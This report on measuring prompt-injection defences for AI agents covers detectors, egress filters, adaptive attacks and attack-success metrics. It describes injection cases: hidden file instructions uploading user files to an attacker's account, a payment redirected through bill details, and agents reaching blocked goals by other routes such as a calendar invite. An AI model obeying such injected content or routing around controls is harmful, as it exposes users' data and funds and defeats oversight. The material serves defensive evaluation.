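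False alarms also accumulate over a task. If each of k screened outputs has an independent chance f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^k. For 50 outputs and a 1% false-alarm rate, that is 39%. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of clean AgentDojo outputs. Although the tasks had only three or four outputs each, a system that stopped at every alarm would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

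### Detectors against adaptive attackers

The most serious evidence against detectors comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its rules. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero.

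Four of the twelve defences were detectors. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors could not have flagged them without many more false alarms on benign data. The automated attacker had a considerable advantage because it received the detector's score after each attempt. None of the twelve was an egress filter or a permission system, so the study does not show how fixed controls would have fared against the same attackers.

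Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. AutoDojo uses an LLM to revise an injection over six rounds, and the LLM receives only the success rate of each version. Against an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the standard static attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without any defence, and PIGuard reduced this to 0%. PIGuard also reduced clean utility, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 89.5% to 54.4%. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in banking, both higher than the static attack's success rate with no detector.

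PIGuard did provide some useful protection against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the detector. On GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, it reduced their success rate from 52.4% to 28.0%, though utility again fell by at least a quarter. Liu found that PIGuard often flags ordinary records, which may explain the loss of utility, since the system then deletes information that the agent needs.

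In one banking case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. The static injection addressed the AI assistant directly, and PIGuard removed almost all of it. In the adaptive version, the attacker's account appeared among the bill's payment details, with nothing phrased as a command, and PIGuard passed the bill unchanged. Attacks like this worked best when users left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. The 54.2% figure covers only four user tasks.

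The fixed controls in the same study had lower attack success rates, but some also greatly reduced utility. Progent lowered utility by at most 7 points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, both agents completed fewer than 7% of tasks with it. ROPE, which blocks sensitive values that come from untrusted content, avoided large utility losses on both benchmarks. Several of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

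### Does a second model improve security?

Shaw's results are discouraging for models that judge actions. An agent running on gpt-5.6-terra faced 43 attacks and 52 legitimate tasks. One attack (2.3%) succeeded without any defence, and one still succeeded when an LLM judge reviewed each call. False rejections rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. The judge's confidence scores had an AUC of 0.63, where AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious item above a legitimate one and guessing would give 0.5.

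These numbers support only a narrow conclusion. False rejections rose from four tasks to six. An agent with no defence cannot reject anything, so it must have failed the original four tasks for other reasons. Only one of the 367 calls the judge reviewed was malicious, so the AUC is hardly informative. Shaw calls the comparison underpowered, but it does show that a judge can have a downside when the model already resists nearly every attack and leaves the judge little to catch.

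Anthropic's later results are much more favourable, though they concern the company's own product. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This comparison matters because Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked auto mode's classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had not been shown.

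The evidence on prompt injection is less clear. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without it was already 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier could make almost no measurable difference. Attacks on OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, at a rate of 19.03% with full access and 5.83% in a mode that reviews actions automatically. The attacks had been optimised against an earlier Claude model and did not adapt to Anthropic's classifier or Codex's reviewer.

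Ambiguous instructions seem to be harder for the classifier to judge than plainly dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of a stress test by other researchers, reports that auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of authorised ones. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, so its rates do not apply to normal use. Fixed rules let some of the unauthorised actions through before they reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of those it checked. This agrees with Anthropic's analysis of its own misses, in which the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

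### The value of an imperfect detector

Supporters of detectors can accept most of this evidence and still argue that a detector does not have to be a barrier to be useful. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" component because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic similarly defends its classifier by comparing it with running an agent without any checks, but still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

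A detector also restricts what an attacker can write. The text has to look harmless to the detector and still persuade the agent to act, and these aims can conflict. Ma and colleagues gave their attacking LLM extra information, including PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed. Its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because it wrote text that passed the filter but was less effective at directing the agent. Nasr and colleagues succeeded far more often with similar feedback, so a stronger attacker can overcome this restriction.

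How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. In the example where 7.4% of alarms were real, there were about 12.5 false alarms for every real one, so acting on alarms is worthwhile if responding to a real one prevents more than 12.5 times the harm that a false one causes. Stopping a fraudulent payment easily meets that test when a false alarm only leads to one retry, as it usually does in Claude Code. It may not when every alarm ends a task or takes up an analyst's time. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for adding warnings or requesting a closer check, and a higher one for blocking automatically.

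Detection also makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. If a detector has an independent 30% chance of flagging each attempt, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of flagging at least one of ten. The operator could then remove the source or suspend the agent before a later attempt succeeds. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an attacker can test wordings on a private copy of a public detector and send only one that passes. The warning is also useful only if somebody can distinguish it from false alarms, which is why Claude Code involves a person after repeated blocks rather than after each one.

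## One success rate for the whole system, or one for each layer

Most of the evidence about egress filters and detectors comes from measuring how often attacks on a complete agent succeed with and without a given control. Some evaluators think this success rate is the right figure to report because it measures the outcome that matters to users. Others want separate results for the model and the software around it, because engineers can't tell from the overall rate which control to repair.

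### The case for a single rate

An attack can succeed even when four layers out of five work, because the attacker needs only one route to the goal and can go around a strong layer. Tests of individual layers may miss the routes between them. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Anthropic, describes two such routes. In one, an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude Code to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 retries. Anthropic's defences inside the model depend on what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user.

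The other route went through Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Cowork's egress filter allowed the upload because it went to an Anthropic address that Cowork needs to reach in order to work. The filter correctly enforced its list of allowed addresses, so only a test of whether a user's files could reach an attacker would have exposed the problem.

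An attack's success can also depend on conditions outside every layer. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated office and customer-service tasks, first with the agent working alone and then with a simulated user who sent messages and could sometimes use tools. The attack success rate rose from 26.9% to 41.1% overall, and from 2.2% to 61.5% on tasks involving marketing campaigns. Tests of isolated components would have missed this increase, though the researchers do not attribute it to the user alone because the two settings differed in several ways.

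Testers can also use a single rate to compare different kinds of defence. A retrained model, a detector and an allowlist have no internal measurement in common, but testers can run the same attacks against all three and count how many succeed, even if they cannot inspect how a product works internally.

### AgentDojo's three measures

Current practice owes much to AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the results on Progent and PIGuard. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and every task is paired with every goal in the same application. The workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals, for example, make 240 of the 629 pairs, which the researchers call security cases.

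After each run, conventional code inspects the application to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use an LLM as a judge, because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three measures.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | user tasks solved with no attack present ÷ all user tasks |
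| Utility under attack | security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects ÷ all security cases |
| Targeted ASR | security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal ÷ all security cases |

Two defences with almost the same attack success rate on GPT-4o differed in utility. A detector that stopped the agent at any alarm reduced the rate to about 8%. A tool filter, which made the model choose its tools before it read any outside content, reduced it to 7.5%. However, the detector's false alarms greatly reduced utility.

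The three measures do not show why each defence failed. Debenedetti and colleagues had to examine the tasks to learn that, in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. Even a perfect tool filter cannot block the attack in those cases.

### Why the number of attempts matters

AgentDojo's basic ASR allows one attempt per case. Debenedetti and colleagues also used a stricter version, in which the attacker wins a case if any attack in a collection succeeds. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by another 10%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) extends this to repeated attempts with Success@N, the share of cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds.

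The same model can score very differently under the two kinds of measure. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic cites these figures as evidence for its model-level defences, such as training and classifiers, not for its sandboxes and egress controls, so neither figure is an attack success rate for a whole product.

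Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way when the number of attempts differs. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. With one attempt, they succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, so comparing that rate with the fifteen-attempt rate for Opus 5 would make the models look similar.

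Testers cannot calculate the attack success rate for many attempts from the rate for one. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the success rate over k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, but real results fall below this. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of five attacker goals on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25, while the formula gives almost 100% for 25 attempts. The table also includes the Opus 4.5 figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

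| Model tested | One attempt | More attempts | Rate predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% within 25 | almost 100% |

The likely reason is that attacks succeed on almost every attempt in some cases and fail on almost every attempt in others, so retries mostly repeat earlier results. For Opus 4.7, rounding in the 0.1% figure could also explain the gap. The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tests used different attacks.

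An ASR can be ambiguous even when the number of attempts is stated. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic allowed its attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculated ASR as a share of all the attacks the model encountered. If an attacker succeeds in one of 100 attempts in each of ten environments, the ASR is 1% as a share of attempts and 100% as a share of environments.

The measured success rate depends as much on the quality of the attacks as on their number. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested them on tasks it had held back. The success rate rose from 11% to 81%. In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and CAISI reports at least one success against every model.

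### What a failed attack can mean

An ASR counts all failed attacks the same way, though some fail only because the model isn't capable enough to carry them out. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had hijacked them. One attack in the travel application asked the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and send an email containing the user's personal information. Its success rate was 0%, but the agent often did one of the two.

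An agent's hesitation can also produce an attack success rate of zero. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt. In the logs, the agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked detail, so the researchers switched to a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification. A company that made the same change for convenience might lose protection it had attributed to the model's resistance to injection.

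### Four outcomes instead of two

In the preprint *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Yuelin Han argues that evaluators should sort failed attacks by the layer that stopped them. Han tested five models from Chinese companies with each of three agent front ends (the software that assembles the context and runs the tools), namely Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Han ran three attacks 20 times on every combination, for a total of 900 runs. In each attack, another agent sent the target a task over a standard messaging protocol and tried to get it to install a program that would pass decoy files to the attacker.

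Han sorted each run into one of four classes using the recorded traffic between the front end and the model. An AI agent made most of these judgements.

| Outcome | What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | The model declined, or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.11% |
| Partly executed | The model began the malicious action, then stopped of its own accord | 124 | 13.78% |
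| Intercepted | The model complied, but the agent software blocked the action | 82 | 9.11% |
| Successful | The attacker obtained the files | 243 | 27.00% |

A conventional report would give only the 27.00% figure. The other rows show that the model stopped 575 attacks and the agent software stopped 82. Han counts every outcome except refusal as a "semantic breach", which gives a breach rate of 49.89%. That rate includes runs in which the model changed course partway through, so it is higher than the share of runs in which the model fully complied.

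Han's interception rate also needs careful reading because its denominator is all 900 attacks, although only 325 got past the model. The software stopped 82 of those 325, a conditional catch rate of 25.2%. If the models had refused more attacks, the interception rate would probably have fallen even with the same blocking rules.

These shares are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use. Han designed the attacks to produce all four outcomes rather than to succeed as often as possible, and fixed their steps in advance so that they could not adapt to the target's replies. The front ends also accepted tasks from any authenticated agent and required no separate permission for dangerous tasks.

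### The same score for opposite reasons

The benefit of the four classes is clearest when the ASR is zero. One attack, disguised as a request to repair a script, failed all 20 times against OpenClaw running the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code. The model never refused, but OpenClaw blocked what it had agreed to do. With the same model, the attack succeeded in all 20 attempts against Claude Code and in 35% of attempts against Hermes.

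Hermes running DeepSeek V4 Pro also had an ASR of zero against another of the three attacks, but there the model refused every time, helped by a warning that Hermes attaches to messages from other agents. Loosening the OpenClaw system's blocking rules would be risky, because the model itself offered no protection against that attack. An operator of the Hermes system should instead be wary of changing the front end, because the same attack on the same model succeeded 90% and 95% of the time with the other two front ends. Either attack could still sometimes succeed, since each zero comes from only 20 runs and has a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 16%.

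The ranking of the front ends by their totals also depends on the measure. Each row in this table covers 300 runs with the same five models and three attacks.

| Front end | Refused | Partly executed or intercepted | Successful | Success rate when the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69.33% | 18.67% | 12.00% | 39% |
| OpenClaw | 35.00% | 41.00% | 24.00% | 37% |
| Claude Code | 46.00% | 9.00% | 45.00% | 83% |

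Attackers succeeded less often against OpenClaw than against Claude Code, even though OpenClaw's models recognised fewer attacks and refused less often. A developer who saw only the success rates could wrongly conclude that the models recognised attacks better inside OpenClaw. OpenClaw did better because the attacks its models did not refuse failed more often. Some of these may have failed because the model stopped halfway, so the last column does not measure OpenClaw's blocking rules alone.

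Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference in success rates (p = 8.6 × 10⁻⁸), although Han cautions that runs on the same front end are not fully independent. The result does not apply to Claude Code as Anthropic supplies it, because none of the five models was a Claude model and Claude Code has no built-in support for the protocol that carried the attacks.

Results also varied by attack. Only one of the 15 combinations, OpenClaw with GLM-5.3, stopped all three attacks every time. Han sees this as another reason to record which layer decided each outcome, because one could not tell from a drop in a single rate which defence a new attack had overcome.

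### Grading attacks by severity

CAISI points out that ASR also treats all successes as equal. The five attacker goals in CAISI's tests ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate of 57% combined trivial outcomes with disastrous ones. Data theft succeeded relatively rarely but would do great damage, while running a malicious script was damaging and often succeeded. CAISI still considers the average useful, but recommends reporting the rate for each goal as well.

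Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, another single-author study, goes further and grades what the agent did in each run.

| Level | Worst result of the attack |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harm: the agent refused or did only the user's task |
| L1 | The agent attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
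| L4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | New access or privileges for someone |
| L6 | A chain of completed harmful actions of increasing severity |

A program assigns the level from the record of tool calls. It counts an action as harm only if the details match the attacker's goal, as when an email goes to the attacker's address, so a message the user wanted is not counted. Three LLM judges that saw only a plain description of each run matched the program's grade in 86% to 97% of cases, but all three graded every L6 chain as L4.

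Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to 410 runs in AgentDojo's workspace. On GPT-4o mini, a tool filter reduced the ASR from 40% to 0%, but one of the 55 filtered runs still reached L4. The agent could no longer send email, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the message there. AgentDojo checked for an email, so it recorded a successful defence. Leaving the calendar tool available was reasonable because the user had asked for a calendar event.

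In a separate comparison, marking outside content with delimiters lowered the ASR on the same model from 48% to 40%, while the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks that got through were more dangerous. With 50 runs in each condition, both changes could easily be due to chance. The undefended runs provide stronger evidence for the scale. Thirty-five of the 50 (70%) reached L3 or higher, but the benchmark counted only 24 successful attacks, so at least 11 runs included a harmful action that the ASR left out.

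The severity scale and Han's classes measure different things. On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, OpenClaw's interceptions would probably be L1 and Hermes's refusals L0, which would distinguish the two zeros. But an L1 rating does not show which control acted, and partial execution could fall at several levels. Han's method, meanwhile, puts all 243 successes in one class regardless of the damage. Han calls the two approaches complementary, and an evaluator with full logs could apply both to the same runs.

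### Where the two sides still differ

Supporters of layer-by-layer results would still keep the overall rate. Han's fourth class is the ASR under another name, and Owiredu-Ashley prints the ASR beside the severity levels. Aleksandrov and colleagues, who keep ASR as their primary measure, accept that one number is not enough even for the whole system. They add pass^k, the chance that an agent stays secure in all of k independent trials. For a task on which the agent was secure in c of n trials, they estimate it as C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n trials. An agent that was secure in four of five trials scores 80% for k = 1, 60% for k = 2 and zero for k = 5.

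Developers can also learn something about layers from overall success rates by measuring the system with and without a group of controls. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no additional safeguards, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards prevented about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones prevented more than 80%. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Claude Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, it reports single-attempt success rates of 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

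This method requires only the ability to switch controls off, not a recording of each layer. However, it measures the safeguards together and does not show how often the model would have complied in the runs where they were active. Han's method does, but it requires a recorder between the agent software and the model, which an outside tester of a hosted product usually cannot install.

There is also disagreement about whether a layer's result can be separated from the system that produced it. The same five models refused 69.33% of attacks inside Hermes and 35.00% inside OpenClaw, so a refusal rate measured in one product may not hold in another. A defender of the single rate can argue that only the complete system has a stable score, and that even this score applies only to one configuration. Han concludes instead that the breakdown is useful because it exposed the front end's influence,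 which developers might otherwise have attributed to the models.

The practical disagreement is over systems like OpenClaw with Kimi, where the attack success rate was zero although the model never refused. A customer choosing between finished products may reasonably accept that result if the test included strong attacks and many attempts. An engineer has to consider what would happen if the test missed a gap in the blocking rules. Cowork's allowlist had such a gap, and once Claude had followed the instructions in the malicious file, no later control stopped the upload.

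## What an egress filter does to the measurement of a detector

OpenClaw's ASR with Kimi K2.7 Code was zero even though the model never refused, and it would still have been zero if the model had refused half the time. This effect is called masking, where a strong layer makes the results look the same whether or not another layer works. Masking is a particular problem for semantic detectors because designers often place a fixed rule after them.

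### Why a complete filter hides the detector

Consider only the attacks that the agent would obey. If a detector catches a share d of them and an egress filter then blocks a share e of the remainder, the share that succeeds is:

(1 − d)(1 − e)

Replacing a detector that catches d₁ with one that catches d₂ lowers this share by (d₂ − d₁)(1 − e), so the filter multiplies the measured difference between two detectors by 1 − e. If the filter blocks 95% of what reaches it, detectors that catch 90% and 10% of attacks differ by 4 percentage points instead of 80. When e = 1, the share is zero for every value of d, and the test cannot distinguish one detector from another, however many attacks it includes.

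Most egress filters block some kinds of attack completely and have no effect on others. Suppose testers launch 1,000 attacks and the agent would obey 400 of them. The filter blocks 360 of these because they send data to destinations that are not on the allowlist. The other 40 do harm without sending anything through the filter, such as by deleting a file or writing a false report. With the filter in place, a detector that catches 90% of each kind lets 4 attacks succeed, and one that catches 10% lets 36 succeed.

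| Test | ASR with the 90% detector | ASR with the 10% detector |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 attacks | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Only attacks that use unlisted destinations | 0% | 0% |
| All 1,000 attacks, with a wider allowlist | 2.2% | 19.8% |

In the last row, somebody has added destinations to the allowlist, so half of the 360 attacks could now pass the filter. The filter no longer covers 220 of the 400 attacks. The better detector misses 22 of those 220, and the worse one misses 198. A company that had tested only unlisted destinations would not have known to expect this difference between the detectors.

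Small tests can miss the difference between the detectors even with the right mix of attacks. OpenClaw's result of zero successful attacks came from 20 runs. In a sample of that size, the worse detector would also show zero 48% of the time under the original allowlist.

### A gateway that hid a broken classifier

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found masking in Barbican, a gateway from their research group that screens traffic between agents and tools. Barbican's early stages block obvious attacks and let through inputs that look harmless. Uncertain inputs go to a small neural classifier, and a final rule blocks anything still unresolved. This rule acts on incoming text rather than outgoing traffic, but it can mask the classifier just as a complete egress filter would.

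The researchers ran 25,000 prompts through Barbican, half of them malicious, and 7,453 reached the classifier. A tokenization error had made the classifier worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.392, but Barbican's overall accuracy of 88.26% did not reveal the problem. Correcting the error raised the AUC to 0.855, but the share of attacks that Barbican caught fell slightly, from 80.67% to 80.34%, and the false-positive rate stayed at 4.16%. Replacing the classifier with Prompt Guard 2, a much stronger public model, changed only 16 decisions. Prompt Guard 2 correctly classified 202 legitimate prompts as benign, but Barbican blocked all of them.

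To find out how much any classifier could achieve in that position, the researchers left the existing one running but replaced its verdicts, first with "malicious" for every input and then with "benign". The first change altered 12 decisions and the second altered 140. Two classifiers can produce different results only on inputs that a benign verdict would release. Compared with always answering "malicious", a classifier can gain at most one correct decision for each legitimate input among those. Barbican had 152 such inputs, all attacks, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than always answering "malicious".

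Prompt Guard 2 had much more influence in an earlier stage, where its scores helped decide which prompts went to the classifier. There it changed 1,015 decisions, raised the catch rate and lowered the false-positive rate.

The study tested one system on prompts rather than on agents at work, and the group's own generator wrote 20,519 of the prompts. Masking also did not occur in a simulation the researchers built from public classifiers. About 48% of the uncertain inputs in the simulation were malicious, and a benign verdict could release more than half of the uncertain inputs. Under these conditions, the classifier made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two constant answers (always "malicious" or always "benign").

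### How a detector can decay unnoticed

An ASR that stays at zero whatever developers change can also mislead them when they tune a detector. If they choose the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms while keeping the ASR at zero, they will end up with a detector that flags nothing, because a complete filter keeps the ASR at zero at every threshold. With the filter in place, the detector's catches don't lower the ASR, but its false alarms still block legitimate content that the filter would have let through.

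The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The system retrieves documents but does not act through tools, and the attacker plants documents that contain false values. A filter that excluded documents missing from an approved list reduced the ASR from 15.7% to 2.3%. Adding a checker that withheld answers it could not confirm from the cited sources reduced the ASR to zero, but it also reduced accuracy from 92% to 32% on questions without an attack. Because the filter had already stopped most of the attacks, the checker could lower the ASR by at most 2.3 percentage points, while the measurement still showed its full effect on accuracy.

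Faults can go unnoticed for the same reason. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş re-ran six versions from Barbican's history. When the token-splitting mistake first appeared, the false-positive rate rose from 43.2% to 64.5%, which anyone watching the totals would have noticed. Developers later removed test prompts from Barbican's memory of known attacks. After that, a benign verdict could no longer release any legitimate input in the test set, so the mistake had almost no effect on the totals. Their reconstruction is partial because they had to use the same classifier file with every version.

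They also introduced four kinds of fault into their simulation and tried to detect each one by comparing the system's decisions before and after the fault. This comparison detected 64 of 68 faults at 17 settings where the healthy classifier made a clear contribution, but 1 of 16 at four settings where a benign verdict could release fewer than 25 legitimate inputs. Monitoring the classifier's AUC worked better for faults in the classifier itself, but detected none of the faults in its threshold or in the rule that acts on its verdict.

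Even a detector without faults can become outdated as attackers change their wording. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* recommends re-tuning detectors monthly or quarterly, using samples of real traffic and test data annotated with the expected verdicts. Developers can tune the detector to match those verdicts, a target that does not depend on the whole system's ASR.

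### Early layers select the attacks that later layers face

Later layers receive only the attacks that earlier layers missed, and these may be unusually hard to detect. Suppose a test contains 80 crude attacks and 20 disguised ones, and the agent would obey all of them. A detector that judges proposed actions catches 90% of the crude attacks and 20% of the disguised ones, for a standalone catch rate of 76%. Developers then add an input detector that stops 70 of the crude attacks. The action detector now receives 10 crude attacks and 20 disguised ones, and it catches 13 of the 30. Its conditional catch rate is 43%, although the detector has not changed. The fall would be smaller if the two detectors had different weaknesses.

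Selection also changes the ratio of attacks to legitimate inputs. In Barbican, 96.8% of the prompts that reached the classifier were malicious, compared with about 30% of the rest. Even after the repair, 93.3% of the classifier's benign verdicts were wrong, mainly because so few of the prompts it received were benign.

By contrast, the model's own refusals can raise a later layer's conditional rate. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested a system that adds fake tools and fake credentials to an agent's environment and checks the values in its tool calls against an allowlist. The system raised an alarm on 35.6% of all attacks against GPT-4o-mini, but on 117 of the 129 attacks (90.7%) that they counted as successful. The lower figure includes attacks that the model refused, which often left no malicious action to detect. The higher figure needs caution because the paper elsewhere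 gives an undefended success rate of 10.0% for the same model, or about 51 successes in 512 runs.

Refusals can also leave too few successful attacks for a useful estimate. Only 17 of 432 adaptive attack runs against Llama 3.3 succeeded. AgentShield detected 12 of those 17, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 47% to 87%. On GPT-5-mini, Rassul and Rashid could not estimate the effect of marking outside content, because no attack succeeded even without the marking.

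Improving one layer can therefore make the next one harder to measure. In the example with 400 obeyed attacks, a detector that catches 90% leaves 40 cases for testing the filter, and one that catches 99% leaves 4.

### When the agent tries another route

The formula (1 − d)(1 − e) treats a block as the end of an attack, but an agent can continue after one. In the recorded traffic for *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han found that models often responded to a blocked action by trying to get the same result another way. Han gives this as the reason agent software intercepted so few attacks, and concludes that blocking rules work only if they cover every equivalent route.

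The share of requests that a filter blocks can therefore be much higher than the share of attacks it stops. If an agent tries three routes and the filter has an independent 90% chance of blocking each one, it blocks all three only 72.9% of the time. The filter's log may also contain several correct blocks from a run in which the attacker eventually succeeded. Han classified runs by their final outcome, so such a run counts as a success for the attacker, not an interception.

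Retries also affect the measurement of a detector that checks actions. Each new attempt gives the detector another chance to catch the attack, but the second action may look quite different from the first. A catch rate per action is therefore not comparable with a catch rate per attack, so testers have to group all the actions from one run before they calculate d or e.

### Measuring the detector despite the filter

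Testers can get around masking in several ways, each of which gives only part of the answer.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Observe-only mode | Each control's verdict on an attack that continues | What the agent does after a block |
| Removing one layer at a time | How far the result depends on that layer | Work that another layer duplicates |
| Testing each layer alone | The layer's standalone performance | The effects of the layers around it |
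| Attacks outside the filter's reach | The detector's effect in the complete system | Its performance on attacks that the filter blocks |

In **observe-only mode**, a control records its verdict but blocks nothing. AWS's guardrail product has a "detect mode" that returns confidence scores without blocking, although AWS recommends "block mode" for prompt attacks. Attacks can succeed when an egress filter is in observe-only mode, so testers need an isolated environment with decoy data. They can then see which attacks the detector misses and which of those the filter would have blocked. AWS warns that developers who call its guardrail directly must set up their own logging, because the service does not automatically publish the results to its monitoring system.

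An observe-only run cannot show whether an agent would retry after being blocked, because its first attempt goes through. It is also a poor way to evaluate controls that change the agent's input. If a detector normally deletes a suspicious sentence, recording its verdict does not show how the agent would have acted on the remaining text. When the model refuses, there is no action for an action detector to classify.

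Testers who cannot turn off blocking can count attempts separately from successes. Lan and colleagues did this in their tests of egress controls, but some controls seemed to change how often the model made an attempt. Such counts are therefore only a partial substitute for observe-only runs.

Developers usually measure each layer's contribution by removing one layer at a time. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences and found that the developers of 16 measured the parts by removing or isolating them. Removing the wrong layer can give a misleading result, as the 360 attacks on unlisted destinations show.

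| Controls on | Successes with the 90% detector | Successes with the 10% detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and filter | 0 | 0 |
| Filter only | 0 | 0 |
| Detector only | 36 | 324 |

Removing either detector changes nothing, which suggests that both are useless. The difference between them appears only when the testers remove the filter.

Published results include both patterns. *AgentVisor* (2026) removed each of three checks in turn. Removing one raised the ASR for direct attacks to 38.95%, and removing the other two raised the ASR for indirect attacks to 13.33% and 8.89%. Each check therefore stopped some attacks that the others missed. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which studies defences for multi-agent systems, reports an ASR of 0.0% on one benchmark for every version that included a local guard on inputs and tool calls, so that benchmark cannot show what the other checks add to the guard. On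 another benchmark, the ASR was 15.0% with the guard alone and 36.6% with a set of semantic checks alone.

Adding layers one by one has a similar weakness. In *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a study of browser agents, the ASR fell from 100% to 86.9%, 39.2% and finally 0.88% as the researchers added three layers. The last layer appears to account for about 38 points of the reduction. But these results don't show how many of the attacks caught by the first two layers it could also have stopped, so it might have received credit for many more if the researchers had added it earlier.

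Testers also have to define what "off" means. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched off Barbican's classifier and let the uncertain inputs continue as allowed, 674 decisions changed. When they left those inputs unresolved, so that the final rule applied, 135 changed. Under Barbican's own procedure for a missing classifier, 12 changed. Overwriting the verdict avoids this ambiguity because the rest of the system works as before.

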